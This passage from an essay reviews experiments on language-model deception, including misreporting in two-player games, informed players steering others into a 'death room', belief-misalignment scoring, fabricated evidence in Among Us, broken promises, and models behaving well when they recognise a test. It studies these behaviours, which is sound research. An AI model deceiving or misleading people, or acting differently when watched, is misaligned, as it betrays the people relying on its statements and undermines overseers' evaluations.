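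A rule against lying works best in an agent that also cares about having accurate beliefs. Ward and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy some definitions of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs. For example, it might avoid checking a doubtful result so that it could keep reporting the result sincerely. An agent that wanted only funding would lose nothing by not checking, but one that wanted to know whether the result was true would have a reason to check.

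## Experiments on language models: deception, goals and accuracy

An experimenter can give a language model a goal and some facts in a prompt, then check whether its messages match the facts, though she can't write beliefs into the model as the designer of the guard robot could. Taylor and Bergen (2025) used this method in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* to find out when models mislead another player without being told to.

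One study tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several smaller open models, in games where two players each choose A or B. The model chose first and wrote a message about its choice, then the other player chose. In the competitive game, Matching Pennies, the model wins if the two choices match and the other player wins if they differ. A model that chose A can therefore win by claiming it chose B, if the other player believes it.

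Each model played each version of the game 144 times. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a misreport when it named the choice the model had not made. Like Krstić, they use a functional definition of deception, so a misreport is deceptive if being believed would help the model reach its assigned goal. All 18 models sometimes misreported, and the highest rate in the competitive game was about half. Four changes to that game show what the misreporting depended on.

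| Change to the competitive game | Models that misreported significantly less (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Both players can get their best result together | 4 |
| Every payoff is zero | 11 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 |

The third change is the most informative because it makes the lie useless without changing the payoffs. The evidence on payoffs is weaker because the effect remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only four models. The moral reminder eliminated misreporting in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often.

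Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests tended to adjust their misreporting more to the situation. Four of the six correlations were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. Qwen and Mistral models with extra training in reasoning also misreported far more in the competitive game than the ordinary versions. The two versions differ in other parts of their training too, so this doesn't show that better reasoning causes deception. Within the Gemma 3 family, size did not predict misreporting.

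Theory predicts that a model will misreport half the time against a fully rational opponent, because the listener learns nothing from messages that are false half the time. But against the trusting listener whom Taylor and Bergen's definition assumes, a model that misreported half the time would win only half its games, while one that always misreported would win them all.

### When the others know that someone knows

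Newer models also deceive without instruction. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, put four models in a game with four rooms, three with food and one "death room". A player scores 2 for being alone in a food room, 1 for sharing it with one other player, 0 for sharing it with two or more, and −1 for entering the death room. One player knows which room is the death room. The prompt tells that player that this knowledge is secret and tells all players to maximise their score.

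The informed player behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of 392 games across eight models. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include staying silent. An outright false statement about a room or about the player's own knowledge was the main behaviour in only one game. More often, the informed player suggested the death room to somebody else or went along with a plan that would send somebody there.

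This probably did not help. The informed player got a food room to itself in 91 per cent of all games, and the figure hardly differed between honest and deceptive players.

Alice could hide her unfavourable result from Bob only because he didn't know she had one, and the informed players were in the same position. When Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew the location of the death room, without saying who, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90 per cent to zero. Some of the remaining deception became more explicit, and the number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42. In nearly all of these, the informed player denied knowing anything when asked. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Claude Opus 5's behaviour, and it still deceived in 76 per cent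 of its games.

The announcement also made honesty more effective. In the original game, at least one player entered the death room in 88 per cent of the games in which the informed player was honest, partly because the others doubted the warnings. After the announcement, this happened in one of 229 honest games. A true statement about who had information was enough to get the warnings heeded, whereas a speaker whose true warnings are ignored might be tempted to invent something more convincing.

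### Belief misalignment

Counting false statements misses a speaker who misleads with true ones, and it treats a harmless slip like a serious lie. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure of what happens to the listener, which they call belief misalignment. They list the relevant facts, and a second language model estimates the listener's credence in each one before and after the conversation. Let *D*₀ be the total distance between the listener's credences and the truth at the start, and *D*ₙ the total after the speaker has made *n* statements. The score is

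(*D*ₙ − *D*₀)/*n*.

A positive score means that the speaker's statements, on average, moved the listener away from the truth. Suppose a buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of four facts about a house, so that *D*₀ is 2. The seller then makes two statements that convince her the roof is new, which is false, and tells her nothing else. The distance rises to 2.5, so the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

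If one of the two statements had instead convinced her, correctly, that the house has a garden, the total would be back at 2 and the score would be zero. The lie and the truth cancel out because the measure doesn't square the distances. The Brier score does, so it penalises false certainty more heavily, and hers would rise from 1 to 1.5.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the belief misalignment measure on four kinds of conversation between models. A seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of statements that a judge model labeled deceptive. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people judge deception partly by its effect on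 the listener.

In the default condition, none of the eight models was instructed to deceive, but the judge model marked about 26 per cent of their statements as deceptive. Belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41, with the highest average in the charity conversations (0.53) and the lowest in bargaining (0.30). These scores measure how listeners' accuracy changed, not how often they were misled. If the rescaling mapped the measure's full range linearly onto 0 to 1, a listener whose accuracy didn't change would score 0.5, and an average of 0.41 would mean that listeners ended up slightly better informed on average.

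Training models to follow instructions and please human raters lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task, but raised the larger one's from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task. Asking the larger model to be truthful did not help, as it then scored 0.75.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama model on the house task with a penalty for belief misalignment. The table compares its results with those of the standard instruction-trained version.

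| Version of the model | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction training | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning cut the score by 77.6 per cent. Task performance fell by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues consider this loss insignificant. The middle row is more relevant to instrumental rationality, because there the model halved its belief misalignment with almost no loss in performance. Much of what misled the buyers was therefore probably not helping the seller.

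### Models that want the group to find the answer

Like Alice, a model trained to reduce belief misalignment aims to make a listener's beliefs more accurate. Such goals are rare in experiments, most of which reward models for points, sales or survival. The few experiments with similar goals differ in what hinders honest communication.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, the one in which a referee knows a candidate's ability. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who had to estimate it. In the simplest case, where the sender's only goal was an accurate estimate, every model reported the number exactly. This is the right policy according to the argument for full disclosure, and the result is the clearest evidence that a purely epistemic goal need not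 produce deception.

When the sender wanted the estimate to be too high by some amount, the models mostly added that amount to the truth. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they would report 0.50 as 0.62. A receiver who takes this literally ends up 0.12 too high, as the sender wants, but one who has learned the habit subtracts 0.12 and recovers the truth, so the exaggeration then gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

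That experiment doesn't test Alice's kind of lie, because the receiver had no tendency to misjudge a true report. The closest test is a version of *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates try to identify the impostor who is killing them. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked each surviving crewmate between messages how likely every player was to be the impostor. A crewmate who had just spoken earned a reward equal to the rise in the crewmates' total credence in the real impostor's guilt. If three crewmates each raised their credence from 0.25 to 0.60, the reward was 1.05, whether the speaker had described something it saw or something it made up.

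The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, some of it false. Sarkar and colleagues report that the crewmates often made up whatever would convince the others to eject the correct impostor. These fabrications are, or at least resemble, noble lies in the sense used here. The researchers also allow that small models may recall events badly, in which case some of the false statements would be mistakes.

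Crewmates trained to interpret the discussion and speak persuasively won about twice as often as crewmates trained only to win. Much of the improvement came from the training in interpretation, and the reward for persuasive speech added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues did not compare lying crewmates with truthful ones, so the lies may have helped the group, hurt it or made no difference.

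The lies may also work better in training than elsewhere, because the training program has access to the impostor's identity and rewards a crewmate only for moving the others towards the right answer. During play, a crewmate who didn't see the murder has to guess. Suppose that invented evidence raises each listener's credence in the real impostor by 0.35 if the accusation is right and lowers it by 0.15 if it is wrong. The lie then improves the group's beliefs on average only if the speaker's credence that the suspect is the impostor is above 0.3. The impostor can invent evidence too. Crewmates who had seen nothing tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

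Withholding the truth can also hurt a group that is looking for it. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The models labelled their own statements, and those playing villagers marked 107 of 150 as deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out. The Seer, who can discover one player's role each night, often delayed sharing the results. Other players' average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57 per cent before it revealed its results to 48 per cent afterwards. The villagers won only ten of the 100 games.

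Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this caution reduced the group's accuracy, but they did not compare the group with one made up of open villagers. Their figures also conflict. The abstract describes 7,320 statements and werewolves who deceived in 31 per cent of turns, but the results cover 324 statements, and the werewolves labelled 76 per cent of theirs as deceptive.

In a better-controlled experiment, *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model different parts of a story about an object that people keep moving. Together the parts were enough to work out where the object ended up. When all five copies were honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When one key witness was instructed to prevent this, the figure fell to 14.2 per cent. The false report kept spreading through honest members even after the liar had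 left. Because the liar was instructed to make the group fail, the experiment measures the effect of sabotage rather than of a noble lie.

Lying to a model is not a reliable way to get information from it either. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) describes a player who invents GPS evidence while questioning a suspect played by a language model. The suspect confesses at once. The model had no way to check whether the evidence existed and went along with the player's story. If it would do the same when playing an innocent suspect, its confession is no better evidence of guilt than those of the students who accepted the blame for crashing a computer.

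None of these experiments directly tested the noble lie. A direct test would give truth-seeking speakers the same evidence, allow only some of them to lie, and compare how accurate their listeners became.

### Invented scenarios

Researchers also place models in invented situations to learn how they would behave in real ones. A model that recognises the test may behave well only because it expects to be watched. Casey and colleagues think that recognising the test would make their models less deceptive, so the true rates of deception are higher than those measured, but they note that a model may care less about consequences it takes to be part of a game. The argument for being honest with models resembles the one economists make for being honest with volunteers. A model that learns to expect false scenarios may also doubt true statements, including instructions and assurances that its developers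 need it to believe. The main drawback of honesty is that announcing a test can remove the behaviour under study, and some situations are too dangerous to create for real. Researchers could tell models in advance that some situations will be invented without saying which, and could promise never to lie in certain kinds of statement, though a model could still guess which situations were invented.

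### Strategy, imitation and intention

Taylor and Bergen's change of turn order is good evidence that misreporting depends on whether it is useful, because the change removes only the model's chance to influence the other player and leaves the payoffs the same. A high rate of misreporting on its own is much weaker evidence. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models announced a choice and then made it, over ten rounds. In one game the players split a restaurant bill, which tempts each of them to order the expensive meal. Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcements 98.4 per cent of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. The players did well because they all ordered cheaply, and the false announcements had no obvious benefit.

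The same models behaved very differently in other games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game and broke it 61.9 per cent of the time in another. In the restaurant game, it went against every announcement it made in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, after seeing the results. It could have learned from those results, though Shi and colleagues warn that it could also have been reacting to the wording of the prompt.

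When Taylor and Bergen told Llama 3 70B more explicitly what the other player knew, it misreported much less in the competitive game. This change could reflect strategic reasoning or just sensitivity to phrasing. Training text also probably includes many descriptions of standard games and of how clever players win them. Adding free-form messages makes the games less familiar, but a model could still be imitating a deceptive character from that text. An imitated lie is as misleading as a calculated one to someone who relies on the model's messages, but the difference matters for predicting what the model will do in a situation unlike any in its training text.

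Whether these behaviours count as deception in the traditional sense depends on whether the model has beliefs and intentions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to induce a belief that the model itself considers false. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition identifies belief and intention from how an agent would have acted under other conditions. Shi and colleagues looked for intention more directly, by asking each model to write a private plan before it made its announcement. In the games with the most promise-breaking, more than 90 per cent of the broken promises were already in the plan. But the model also generated the plan in response to a prompt, and Shi and colleagues treat it as a self-report that may not reflect the process behind the choice. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about intentions, and compare their models to an anglerfish, whose lure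 deceives its prey whether or not the fish intends anything.
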